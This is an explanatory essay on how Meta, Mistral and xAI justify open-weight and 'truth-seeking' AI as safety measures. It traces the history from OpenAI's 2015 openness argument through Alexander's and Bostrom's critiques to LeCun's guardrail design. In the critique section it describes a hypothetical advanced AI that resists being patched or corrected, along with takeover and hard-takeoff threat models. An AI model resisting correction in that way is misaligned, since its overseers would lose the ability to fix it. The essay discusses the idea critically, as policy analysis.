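# Open weights and truth-seeking AI as safety claims at Meta, Mistral and xAI

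## The three companies and the words they argue over

The companies that build the most capable AI systems disagree about what makes those systems safe. The disagreement sharpened after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and brought large language models, programs that learn to write from vast amounts of text, to the general public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their models before release, keep them on their own computers and let outsiders use them only as a service. Meta and the French company Mistral AI argued instead that publishing models, which spreads control over them, makes AI safer. xAI, Elon Musk's company, argued that safety depends on what an AI aims at, and that the best aim is to seek the truth.

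### Meta, Mistral and xAI

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is the oldest of the three. It opened an AI research laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and turned to frontier language models (those near the best that anyone has built) in 2023 with a family called Llama. That July it made Llama 2 free for research and commercial use, while Google and OpenAI kept their models confidential, as Confino reported in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source* (2023). Two years later Meta rebuilt its AI work from the ground up, and a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, released the first of a new family of models in April 2026, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*. The strongest members of that family in late 2026 are the Muse Wonder models, which Meta offers through its own service. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) reported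 state-of-the-art results for them on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on a user's behalf. An AFP story, TechCentral.ie's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026), put the company's expected spending for 2026 at up to $145 billion, nearly double that of 2025. Meta also published a smaller model, Glimmer, in August, so it now publishes some models and keeps others on its own service.

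Arthur Mensch, formerly of DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, formerly of Meta, founded Mistral, a much smaller company, in Paris in 2023. It raised €105 million within four weeks of its launch. Mensch saw an opening in Europe, telling Sifted in *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) that many customers there "won't be willing to rely on American providers". That is still the commercial pitch. In September 2026 Samsung Electronics led a €3 billion funding round for the company, as Euronews reported in *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026). Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* gives a valuation of more than €21 billion and lists over 125 large enterprises as customers, including Airbus and HSBC. "Sovereign" here means that customers keep control of their data, their models and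 the computers that run them. The announcement is about dependence on suppliers and omits the safety argument that Mistral made in its first year. Competition in open-weight models has meanwhile grown, above all from China, where Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have released advanced and cheaper ones.

Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023 after a dispute over control of OpenAI, which he had co-founded in 2015. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 at a reported value of about $250 billion. xAI struggled in the months that followed. *Musk’s Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI’s Struggles* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports more than 50 departures to competitors, a 60% fall in Grok downloads since January and a lag of about five months behind OpenAI's best model. In May xAI rented out a whole data centre, Colossus 1, to Anthropic, which Musk had earlier called "evil".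 By July he conceded that nobody had released a model as good as Anthropic's (Zimmermann, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*, 2026). The autumn went somewhat better. SpaceX had by then bought the coding company Cursor, and in September it released Grok 4.7, which beat one of Anthropic's models on tests of legal work and chip design but trailed OpenAI's newest model on chip design (Deutscher, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, 2026). Musk still expected the next version, Grok 4.8, to fall short of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but thought Grok 5 could overtake it within months (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026).

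### What it means to publish a model

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called *weights* or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. What the model can do depends on them. Mistral's first model had seven billion weights. Stored at two bytes each, which is common, they take up about 14 gigabytes, and a good laptop can hold and run the model. A company that releases *open weights* lets anyone download, run and modify them. A *closed model* stays on its maker's machines, and users send it requests over the internet and receive answers.

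A doctor who wants help summarising letters about patients can download a model and run it on a computer disconnected from the internet, so the letters stay on that computer. She can *fine-tune* the model (train it a little further) on a few hundred of her own summaries, until it writes the way her clinic does. She can keep that version for as long as she likes, even if the maker later regrets releasing the model. If she uses a closed model instead, the letters go to the maker's computers. The maker also decides which changes to allow, and could later withdraw the model. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service and check the examples that customers send.

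The maker of a closed model can also notice abuse and cut off an account, but a company that has released its model's weights can't do either with the doctor's copy. This matters because someone else can fine-tune the same model on compliant answers to dangerous requests and remove its tendency to refuse them.

Open weights fall short of *open source* in the strict sense. Programmers use that term for software whose code anyone may study, change and rebuild. The equivalent for a model would include its training code and a detailed account of its training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition for software, required both in its definition for AI in October 2024. The Llama models do not meet that definition. Llama 2 also came with a policy that forbids uses such as crime and warfare, as Confino noted, whereas an open-source licence may not restrict how people use the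 software. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, nonetheless announced in 2023 that Meta was "open-sourcing" Llama 2, and in August 2026 he still wrote about "American open source models" on the day that Meta released an open-weight one.

The looser usage can make published models sound easier to inspect than they are. The AFP story in TechCentral.ie described weights as the rules that govern how a system behaves, and closed models as black boxes. But weights are billions of unlabelled numbers, from which researchers can, with effort, work out some of what goes on inside a model. Most outsiders mainly gain the freedom to run experiments on the model without asking permission, which is valuable but is not the same as being able to read how it works.

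### Safety at the guarded labs

By 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treated safety largely as a set of precautions that the maker takes. One was testing before release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after more than fifty outside experts had tried to draw dangerous behaviour out of it, a practice called red-teaming. Another was staged release. In 2019 OpenAI had published an earlier model, GPT-2, in four sizes over nearly nine months, smallest first, so that it could watch for abuse before each larger release. The labs also kept the weights of their best models private, which let them filter requests, ban users and correct a model after its release. In September 2023 Anthropic added a written policy that ties the strength of its safeguards to what tests show its models can do.

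OpenAI had once favoured openness, but Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said in March 2023 that this had been a mistake. In an interview that Confino quoted, he predicted that within a few years everyone would see that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise". His claim was more about where the technology was heading than about the models that existed then.

Meta took some of the same precautions as the guarded labs, including having outside testers red-team Llama 2 before its release. It differed from them in then making the weights public, after which a maker can no longer enforce its own rules by technical means. Mistral went further and released its first model without any moderation mechanisms. Mensch said at a conference that whoever builds an application on top of the model is responsible for distributing AI safely, though he accepted that companies like his should supply tools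 for doing so.

### The dangers in dispute

Two kinds of harm recur throughout the debate. *Misuse* means that people use an AI for bad ends. Mistral's first model raised this concern early on. Sifted reported that it would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, while Llama, ChatGPT and Google's Bard all refused. *Loss of control* means that an AI acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it, which can happen without a malicious user. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Either kind of harm could in principle become that severe, for example through an engineered pandemic or an AI that takes power for itself. In 2023, people who spoke of existential risk from AI usually meant loss of control.

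*Alignment* is the work of making an AI's goals match what people intend. The definition doesn't specify which people, and the three companies answer that differently. Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 that superintelligence should be spread widely, to "give every person the ability to direct it". In 2023, Mensch thought that a model should be able to answer anything, and that developers should then tell it what it may and may not answer. Musk wants an AI whose main aim is to understand the world and state what is true, which a user may not always want to hear.

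*Superintelligence*, in the sense that matters for these arguments, is AI that surpasses human ability in nearly every field. Two looser uses are now common. Meta describes its current models as a step toward "personal superintelligence", by which it means capable assistants for the billions of people who use its products. And President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that American government documents would from then on use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Musk agreed soon afterwards to rename xAI's successor within SpaceX from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, as Reuters reported in *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). Neither the slogan nor the new name implies that any system has passed human ability. (The company's safety claims date mostly from its years as xAI, and the old name remains the clearer one.)

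A *hard takeoff* is a very fast rise from modest to superhuman AI that leaves little time to react. The case for openness depends partly on whether one is likely. If AI improves gradually, people who hold published models have time to find faults in them and respond to what others do with their copies. If the rise takes days or weeks, the first system to get far ahead might be impossible to correct before anyone else could respond, even if many people had copies of the previous generation.

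The three companies split on existential risk. Meta and Mistral largely dismissed it in 2023 and 2024. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, ridiculed the fear that AI would take over the world, and argued that people who hold it are projecting a human urge to dominate onto machines that need not have one. Mensch said in 2024 that he did not believe in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas, and likened talk of it to religion. Both companies worried more that a few firms would end up controlling the technology.

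In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months, and he founded xAI the same year. Like the guarded labs, he accepted that superintelligence might destroy humanity, but he proposed a different remedy. He argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe would prefer to keep humans in it because they are interesting.

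The two challenges to the guarded labs therefore depend on different evidence. Meta and Mistral's case holds only if loss of control is improbable, or at least slow enough for others to resist. Convincing signs that AI systems can escape their operators would weaken that case even if publishing weights did not increase misuse. Musk already expects this danger, so such signs would not undermine his argument. His argument fails if an AI can seek the truth and still harm people, or if nobody knows how to reliably train a model to seek the truth.

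## The 2015 argument that openness makes AI safe

The idea that spreading AI widely makes it safer is older than Meta's and Mistral's models. Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, argued for it when they launched OpenAI on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. They saw Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, as a rival. In May 2015 Altman had written to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first.

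### The founders' reasoning

OpenAI (2015) announced itself in a short statement, and Musk and Altman explained the thinking behind it in an interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy. The main exchanges appear in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay that the blogger Scott Alexander wrote against the plan six days later. Together, the statement and the interview yield an argument with five premises:

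1. *AI may surpass humans.* The founders expected AI, in the extreme case, to match people on virtually every intellectual task. When Levy asked whether OpenAI's own work could surpass human intelligence, Altman said he expected it to.
2. *The worst case is one AI or one owner.* Altman wanted to avoid "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". If it went wrong, or a malicious person got hold of it, nothing could counteract it.
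3. *Many AIs, tied to many people's wills, would contain bad actors.* Most people are good, Altman argued, and together they restrain the few who are not. He expected the same of many AIs in many hands.
4. *Giving results away produces many AIs in many hands.* OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world.
5. *People can trust a laboratory without shareholders to give its results away.* Altman contrasted OpenAI with Google, which had investors to enrich.

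If all five hold, the safest thing to do with a powerful AI is to share it. Altman drew that conclusion, telling Levy that even if OpenAI's work surpassed human intelligence, "it will just be open source and useable by everyone".

The safety claim rests mostly on the idea that having many AIs would keep bad actors in check, which Zuckerberg later also argued for Meta. This idea assumes that AIs do what their owners want and that defenders with AI can stop attackers with AI. Altman acknowledged that an AI might go "off the rails", but he relied on the other AIs to deal with that too.

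Whether publishing would put AI in many hands depends on whether ideas or computing power are scarcer. Openness in 2015 mostly meant sharing papers and code, and a rival would still need computers to use them. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, at first thought ideas were scarcer. In a February 2016 email that OpenAI (2024) later published, he told Musk that the field lacked key ideas and that large computing clusters, though well worth having, mattered less. If he was right, publishing ideas would do much to help rivals catch up, but if computing power was the real constraint, the owners of the largest data centres would stay ahead despite publication.

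The founders were also less sure than they sounded. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the press release on launch day, with the statement that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) used the same wording a day later. On OpenAI's website the phrase now ends at "as possible". Alexander quoted it that way on 17 December, so the company probably dropped "safely" within a week. The word makes safety a limit on how widely to distribute AI, whereas in the interview wide distribution produces the safety. Altman had planned for a limit. He wrote to Musk in November 2015 that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

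### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander opened his reply with a parable. In 1920, some far-sighted elites worry that one country will control the world's uranium and use atomic bombs to rule everyone else. They invent a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T Ford, and they send instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but any builder who makes a mistake blows up a hemisphere, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

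The argument behind the parable came largely from Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had brought the fear of losing control of AI to a wide audience. Levy had asked what would happen if a "Dr. Evil" used OpenAI's work. Alexander was more afraid of a "Dr. Amoral", who means no particular harm but wants to finish first and does not stop to test. His competitor, Dr. Good, understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test for years if necessary. Dr. Amoral would win a fair race because he skips the tests. The hope had been that the best researchers would see the stakes and join Dr. Good, giving that team a long lead. But if Dr. Good's team publishes as it goes, Dr. Amoral can download the design and switch it on while they are still testing it.

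The danger is greatest in a hard takeoff, and Alexander gave evolutionary reasons to expect one. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons, and that last step seems to have required only modest changes to the brain. He suspected that researchers who had worked out the basic principles might likewise go from animal-level to superhuman AI mostly by adding computing power. There would then be very little time between the first useful AI and one that nobody controls, and giving everybody an AI would achieve nothing. But much of the progress from spears to nuclear weapons came from people accumulating knowledge over generations, so it is at best suggestive evidence of how fast a single mind can improve.

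His stronger objection was to the word "use". Levy, Musk and Altman all discussed who would use a superhuman AI, as though someone certainly could. Alexander joked that if Dr. Evil managed it, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because he didn't expect anyone to have that much control over the first superintelligence. He argued that computers do what their programmers tell them, which is often different from what the programmers meant. When Google Maps occasionally suggested driving off a cliff, Google could quietly patch it. An AI more capable than its makers might understand that they had made a mistake and still prevent the patch, because the patch would stop it from pursuing its goals. Tests on a weak version would not show that a much stronger one was safe. Making such a system safe would take long, careful work before anyone switched it on, and publishing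 the design would leave no time for that work.

Alexander also asked what OpenAI was trying to prevent that could be as bad as extinction. He argued that people had once feared Microsoft would take over the internet, but Apple and Google overtook it, and that governments can regulate or break up a company that grows too powerful. If an AI could defeat the American military before the government reacted, that would be a hard takeoff, in which OpenAI's plan fails anyway. This is the weakest part of the essay, because Windows never gave Microsoft the means to rule anyone, and a government could itself be the single owner that Altman feared. Alexander granted that a company ruling the world would be bad, but did not put it on the same scale as human extinction. However, a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would also be an existential risk, since humanity would survive but lose its prospects.

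Alexander acknowledged that each side is right in some circumstances. If AI advances slowly and people can correct it along the way, many comparable systems will exist, and the main question becomes who controls them. OpenAI's plan makes sense then, provided that defence can keep up with attack. If AI advances fast and is hard to control, more copies mean more people who can start a disaster, and Alexander's argument is difficult to answer.

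The mixed cases are harder to judge. If the rise is fast but control is easy, whoever finishes first gets whatever they want, as Altman feared. Publishing would not create a balance, because whoever could act on the published work soonest would finish first, and Alexander conceded that Dr. Evil would then be a real worry. If the rise is slow and control is hard, outsiders have time to find faults in published systems, but careless developers also have time to copy those systems, so much depends on how bad the early failures are. Every version of OpenAI's argument requires slow progress. Between 2015 and 2026, AI improved gradually and several companies kept pace with one another, which resembles the founders' picture more than a hard takeoff but does not rule out a much faster rise later.

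### The emails of 2 January 2016

Alexander's essay reached OpenAI's founders through their main rival, DeepMind. On 2 January 2016 DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, emailed Musk about the interviews that Musk and Altman had been giving. He presumed Musk realised that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem". He wrote that it might increase the risk to the world, linked to the essay and asked for counter-arguments. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the record of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Earlier releases had blacked out the sender's name, and the public learned that it was Hassabis through the 2026 trial.

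He was hardly neutral. OpenAI's founders had set it up as a counterweight to his company, DeepMind, and a more secretive OpenAI would have been less help to everyone trying to catch up. That is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but somebody else had made it in public, and he was pointing to it.

Musk forwarded the email, and Sutskever's reply contained no counter-arguments. He fairly restated Alexander's case that if a hard takeoff happens and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe one. He concluded that as AI got closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still considered sharing everything the right strategy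 in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

In the interview, publishing was meant to give the world many AIs. By the time of Sutskever's email, it had become a way to hire researchers, and OpenAI planned to build its AI in private and eventually share the benefits. A laboratory that succeeds at this becomes, at least for a while, the single owner that Altman had warned Levy about, and the public has to rely entirely on its good intentions.

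The founders were partly open about this reservation. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote in a draft answer to a *Wired* fact-checker that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the answer, and the following month he was still telling people that they had created OpenAI to keep AI's power widely distributed.

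### Racing and the lead needed for safety

Bostrom (2016) addressed the question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which was, as far as he knew, the first academic work to do so directly. He used "openness" to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and ideas freely. He thanked Hassabis, among many others, for comments.

In the short term he expected mostly gains, because software costs almost nothing to copy and free release lets more people use it. The effect on later research is less clear. Companies may invest less in ideas that rivals can take, but laboratories that share their research duplicate less of each other's work, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. He guessed that if a laboratory chose to be somewhat more open, it would speed up progress a little, and that this would do more good than harm.

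For the long term, he separated two problems. The *control problem* is how to design an advanced AI that does what its designers intend. The *political problem* is how to get the people who hold such an AI to use it for the common good. Openness affects both, mainly because it makes the race between developers closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in their computers and data, and more of them reach the frontier at about the same time.

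A tight race makes the control problem harder. If a safety mechanism takes six more months to build and test once the rest of the AI works, a developer with a year's lead can wait for it, but one with a month's lead would lose first place by waiting. Among many competitors, at least one will probably go ahead without the mechanism. Similarly, if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer who is comfortably ahead can accept that handicap. On this view, openness shrinks the lead that a careful developer could use to make its AI safe. The argument works only if the leader is careful, and OpenAI's founders did not trust Google with a lead.

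Openness looks better on the political problem, because it makes a monopoly less likely. Bostrom quoted Musk's remark to Levy that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". But Bostrom thought openness could backfire here too, and illustrated how with a model that he called too simple to be realistic. Building the AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. Over *y* years, someone working alone finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. A group of *n* people finds each idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), so the group is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to find them all.

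If a group has ten members and *ry* is 0.1, it is about 13,000 times as likely as the loner to find all five missing ideas. If other people have already published four of them, the group is less than seven times as likely to find the fifth. So openness improves the chances that some very small group develops advanced AI first and captures the future if the last obstacle is an idea, but it favours governments and rich companies if the last obstacle is hardware. Bostrom could not say which obstacle would come last.

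He doubted that having many AIs would solve the control problem, partly because laboratories that build on the same published code may all reproduce the same flaw. He did see some safety benefits. Outsiders can correct a team's wishful thinking about its own system, and he thought developers should share safety techniques in almost any case. Overall, he tentatively concluded that for anyone mainly concerned with existential risk, the tighter race counts against openness about science and code.

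Bostrom also considered starting open and closing later, the course Sutskever had proposed in private. Early openness does little harm, he wrote, because what a laboratory publishes long before the final stage would have spread by then anyway. But if a laboratory can reverse its openness, the policy "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share advanced AI. The policy then keeps the short-term gains but loses much of the protection against monopoly, which was the reason Musk and Altman had given for openness.

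Others considered which parts of an AI system could be shared safely. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, thought that developers could share papers and data fairly safely, because it is hard to rebuild a system from those alone, but that releasing all the code needed to run an AGI (artificial general intelligence) would be extremely unsafe. She suggested publishing the code that sets an AI's objective, so that the public could check it, and withholding the code that pursues that objective. By her reasoning, releasing trained weights would also be dangerous, since anyone who has them needs only modest extra code to have a working system.

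### OpenAI's retreat

By about 2017, OpenAI said on its website that it would not keep information private for private benefit, but that in the long term it expected to create formal processes for withholding technology over safety concerns. It went further in its April 2018 charter, where it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published. It also worried that AGI development would, in its late stages, become a race that left no time for precautions, and promised to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building AGI first. That promise addresses Bostrom's problem more directly than openness does, although OpenAI itself would decide when it applied.

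The need for money also changed the plan. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had grown ten to a hundred times larger. The next month he wrote that OpenAI should "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", which was close to the opposite of what he had told Musk in early 2016. If leadership depends on hardware, publishing ideas does not spread power very far, and a laboratory that seeks an overwhelming hardware advantage is not trying to produce many equal AIs. Such a laboratory also needs far more money than donors were giving. According to OpenAI (2024), the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from others, out of the $1 billion announced. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company within the non-profit that could take investment and pay capped returns.

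The founders had meanwhile begun to worry that one of them could become the single owner they feared. According to an account OpenAI published while Musk was suing it, he demanded a majority of the shares in the planned company, full control and the post of chief executive. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship, and told him it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator. Musk left the board in February 2018.

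OpenAI first prominently held back a model in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in stages. It feared that ordinary bad actors would use the largest version to mass-produce fake news and spam, which was a different concern from the hard takeoff Sutskever had discussed in 2016. When OpenAI published the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, which could mean that the delay had helped or that it was unnecessary. OpenAI never published the weights of the next model, GPT-3, and sold access instead. With GPT-4, in March 2023, it also withheld the model's size and training method, citing both competition and safety.

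In an interview published the same week, Sutskever called openness a mistake. "Flat out, we were wrong," Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying. He was more measured a month later in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). He accepted that open-source AI keeps power from concentrating in the hands of those who build AI, but he still thought it would be irresponsible to open-source the powerful models of the future. He did not think the models of 2023 were that capable yet.

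A year later, OpenAI gave a different account. Responding to Musk's lawsuit in March 2024, it quoted Sutskever's 2016 email and Musk's "Yup" to show that Musk had always understood that the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI. (The quotation stops just before the remark about recruitment.) If so, it is not obvious what OpenAI had been wrong about. The emails support the later account of the founders' private views, at least from January 2016. But three weeks before Sutskever's email, Altman had told Levy that everyone would be able to use a superhuman AI from OpenAI as open source, and people outside the company had only such public statements to judge by. OpenAI did release two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025, but it kept its strongest models closed.

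### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who by then looked to truth-seeking AI for safety, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, arguing that they had turned a charity into a business. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. The court had to decide whether the founders' dealings with Musk had created a charitable trust, whether the defendants had violated it when they restructured OpenAI, and whether they had unjustly enriched themselves (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). These questions concerned the non-profit structure, which in 2015 had been the public's reason to trust OpenAI, more than the publication of research. Altman still defended the old fear of a single owner, testifying that part of the reason they started OpenAI was that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person" (AP, *Jury sides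 with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case. The jury answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form (The Decoder, 2026), so neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise made at its founding. Musk said he would appeal.

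## Meta's case: scrutiny, wide access and a balance of power

In March 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online. Meta had announced the model days earlier and was sharing it only with researchers it approved case by case. CyberScoop reported that a download link appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and that copies spread quickly. Meta could no longer control who used LLaMA, but it said it would continue its open research, according to Fortune (2023). Within five months it was publishing weights deliberately, and over the next three years Zuckerberg developed a safety argument for wide access to AI.

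### From a leak to a policy

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak on 6 June 2023 (U.S. Senate, 2023). They accepted that outsiders who have the full model can find its weaknesses and share fixes, and that leaving AI to a few companies could entrench those companies. But they thought that, at least for now, makers of closed models could respond to abuse better. ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the user pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, whereas LLaMA wrote it. The senators also thought Meta should have foreseen the leak, and they saw no sign that it had assessed the consequences.

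They asked whether Meta had any guidelines for deciding when not to make a model public, for instance because of its capabilities. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to "an open science-based approach". Six weeks after the letter, Meta (2023) announced Llama 2, with Microsoft as its preferred partner, and this time offered the weights to the general public.

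Zuckerberg came closer to answering the senators' question in September, in *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023). At a meeting hosted by four senators, he said that Meta's people were "not zealots" about open source and that closed models were good too. He gave four reasons for openness "based on where the technology is now". First, American companies should set the standard that the world uses, since the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi. Second, Meta could build in safeguards before release by choosing the training data and red-teaming the model. Third, more people examine open software, so they find and fix more of its flaws. Fourth, free access helps small businesses compete. He added that "we'll reconsider this approach" if AI systems came close to superintelligence, but he did not say how anyone would tell that they were close.

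LeCun (2023) made a similar case to the Senate Intelligence Committee six days later, in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, and he too said that not every model should be open. He added that if American companies opened their current tools, the whole field would help to improve them, and the United States would advance faster than its adversaries could build on what it had released. At this stage, then, Meta was defending the release of 2023's models without committing to release later ones.

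Mistral publicly sided with Meta that October, when LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta and Mensch, Cédric O and Charles Gorintin of Mistral signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The signatories accepted that malicious people can abuse open models, but argued that the same is true of closed ones and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control could protect society. Mozilla displays 82 of the 1,821 signatories at the top of its list, and none of those 82 gave xAI as an affiliation.

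The statement is weaker than Meta's own case. Its signatories, who included the security expert Bruce Schneier and the journalist Maria Ressa, said that they disagreed about how to manage and release open-source AI. Someone could sign it and still want Meta to withhold a particular model. The statement is correct that people also abuse closed models, but that doesn't establish whether they abuse open or closed models more.

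Speaking for himself, LeCun was blunter. That month he accused Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of spreading fear to win regulation that would suit them. The catastrophe he feared was that "a small number of companies will control AI", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023).

### Why LeCun was not afraid

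LeCun's confidence rested on beliefs about what AI is and how it will develop, and someone could share those beliefs and still oppose open weights. He set out most of them in two TIME interviews, *Yann LeCun* in 2023 and another in January 2024.

LeCun argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He said humans have that drive because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, while orangutans, which are clever but solitary, have no use for it. People would set an AI's goals, and nobody would make domination one of them because the product wouldn't sell. The interviewer objected in 2024 that people with an urge to dominate do end up in power, and asked what would happen if one of them programmed that urge into an AI. LeCun answered that it would then be "my good AI against your bad AI", with smarter, good systems taking down the bad ones as police and armies do. When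 the interviewer pointed out that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which open-source AI would not give anyone, LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns anywhere.

The orangutan example is a good answer to the claim that intelligence by itself produces ambition, but it does less to address Alexander's worry about an AI that resists being patched, because such an AI need not want to rule anybody.

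LeCun also expected progress to be gradual. He compared the fear of a sudden takeover to imagining that someone in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people in it without a test flight. Engineers made jets safe over decades, using methods few outsiders could follow, and he expected the same of AI. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died along the way. The analogy works if each failure is small enough for the survivors to learn from, so it relies on the same assumption of slow progress as OpenAI's 2015 argument.

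LeCun also thought that language models were a poor route to human-level intelligence, and in the 2024 interview he supported this with a calculation. A large model learns from about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, or fifty times as much. LeCun concluded that most human knowledge comes from experience of the physical world and is missing from text. However, the comparison counts only raw data, and a child may learn much less from a second of watching a wall than a reader learns from a sentence.

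LeCun said the "first-order answer is yes" when asked whether openness would still be right for AI near human level. His main reason was political. He expected people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and argued that they need a variety of assistants for the same reason they need a variety of newspapers. He granted that future systems were "a different story" when it came to misuse, but thought fast, open progress would keep the good side ahead.

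### Guardrails by construction

LeCun proposed a design for making advanced AI safe, which he called *objective-driven AI*. Current chatbots produce an answer one token at a time, and fine-tuning only makes bad answers less likely. In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) called instead for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

Such a system has a *world model*, a learned component that predicts what will follow from an action. If *s*ₜ is the state of the world at step *t* and *a*ₜ is an action, the model estimates the next state as *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). Before acting, the system searches for a sequence of actions with a low task cost *C*, which measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, while keeping guardrail costs *G*₁, *G*₂ and so on below fixed limits throughout. For a household robot that has to bring coffee, *C* is low when the cup stands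 on the table, and one guardrail limits how fast the arm may move near a person. The quickest plan might break that limit by swinging hot coffee past a child, and the robot would reject it before moving. LeCun told TIME in 2023 that a system like this "by construction" cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails. He thought designing the guardrails was manageable because it resembles writing laws for people.

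The guarantee covers only what the system predicts, so if the world model wrongly predicts that the child will stand still, the plan passes the check and the child still gets burned. Specifying the guardrails is harder, because although arm speed is easy to measure, "do not harm people" has to be turned into a number that a machine can compute in situations nobody has foreseen. The harder a system searches for plans that score well, the more likely it is to find one that scores well and still harms people. Human laws have the same gaps, but judges can interpret the wording afterward, and most people agree with a law's purpose enough not to look for loopholes.

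Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, replied to LeCun in an online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. They found his proposal hard to criticise because it had so few specifics. Their main objection was that companies grow AIs through training and cannot make them care about guardrails, and that good behaviour in a young system is weak evidence of what a mature one will pursue. This objection only partly applies to LeCun's proposal, because he wanted to check an AI's plans against guardrails, not train it to care about them. It does apply to every part of the design that has to be learned, including the world model and any measure of harm too complicated to write by hand.

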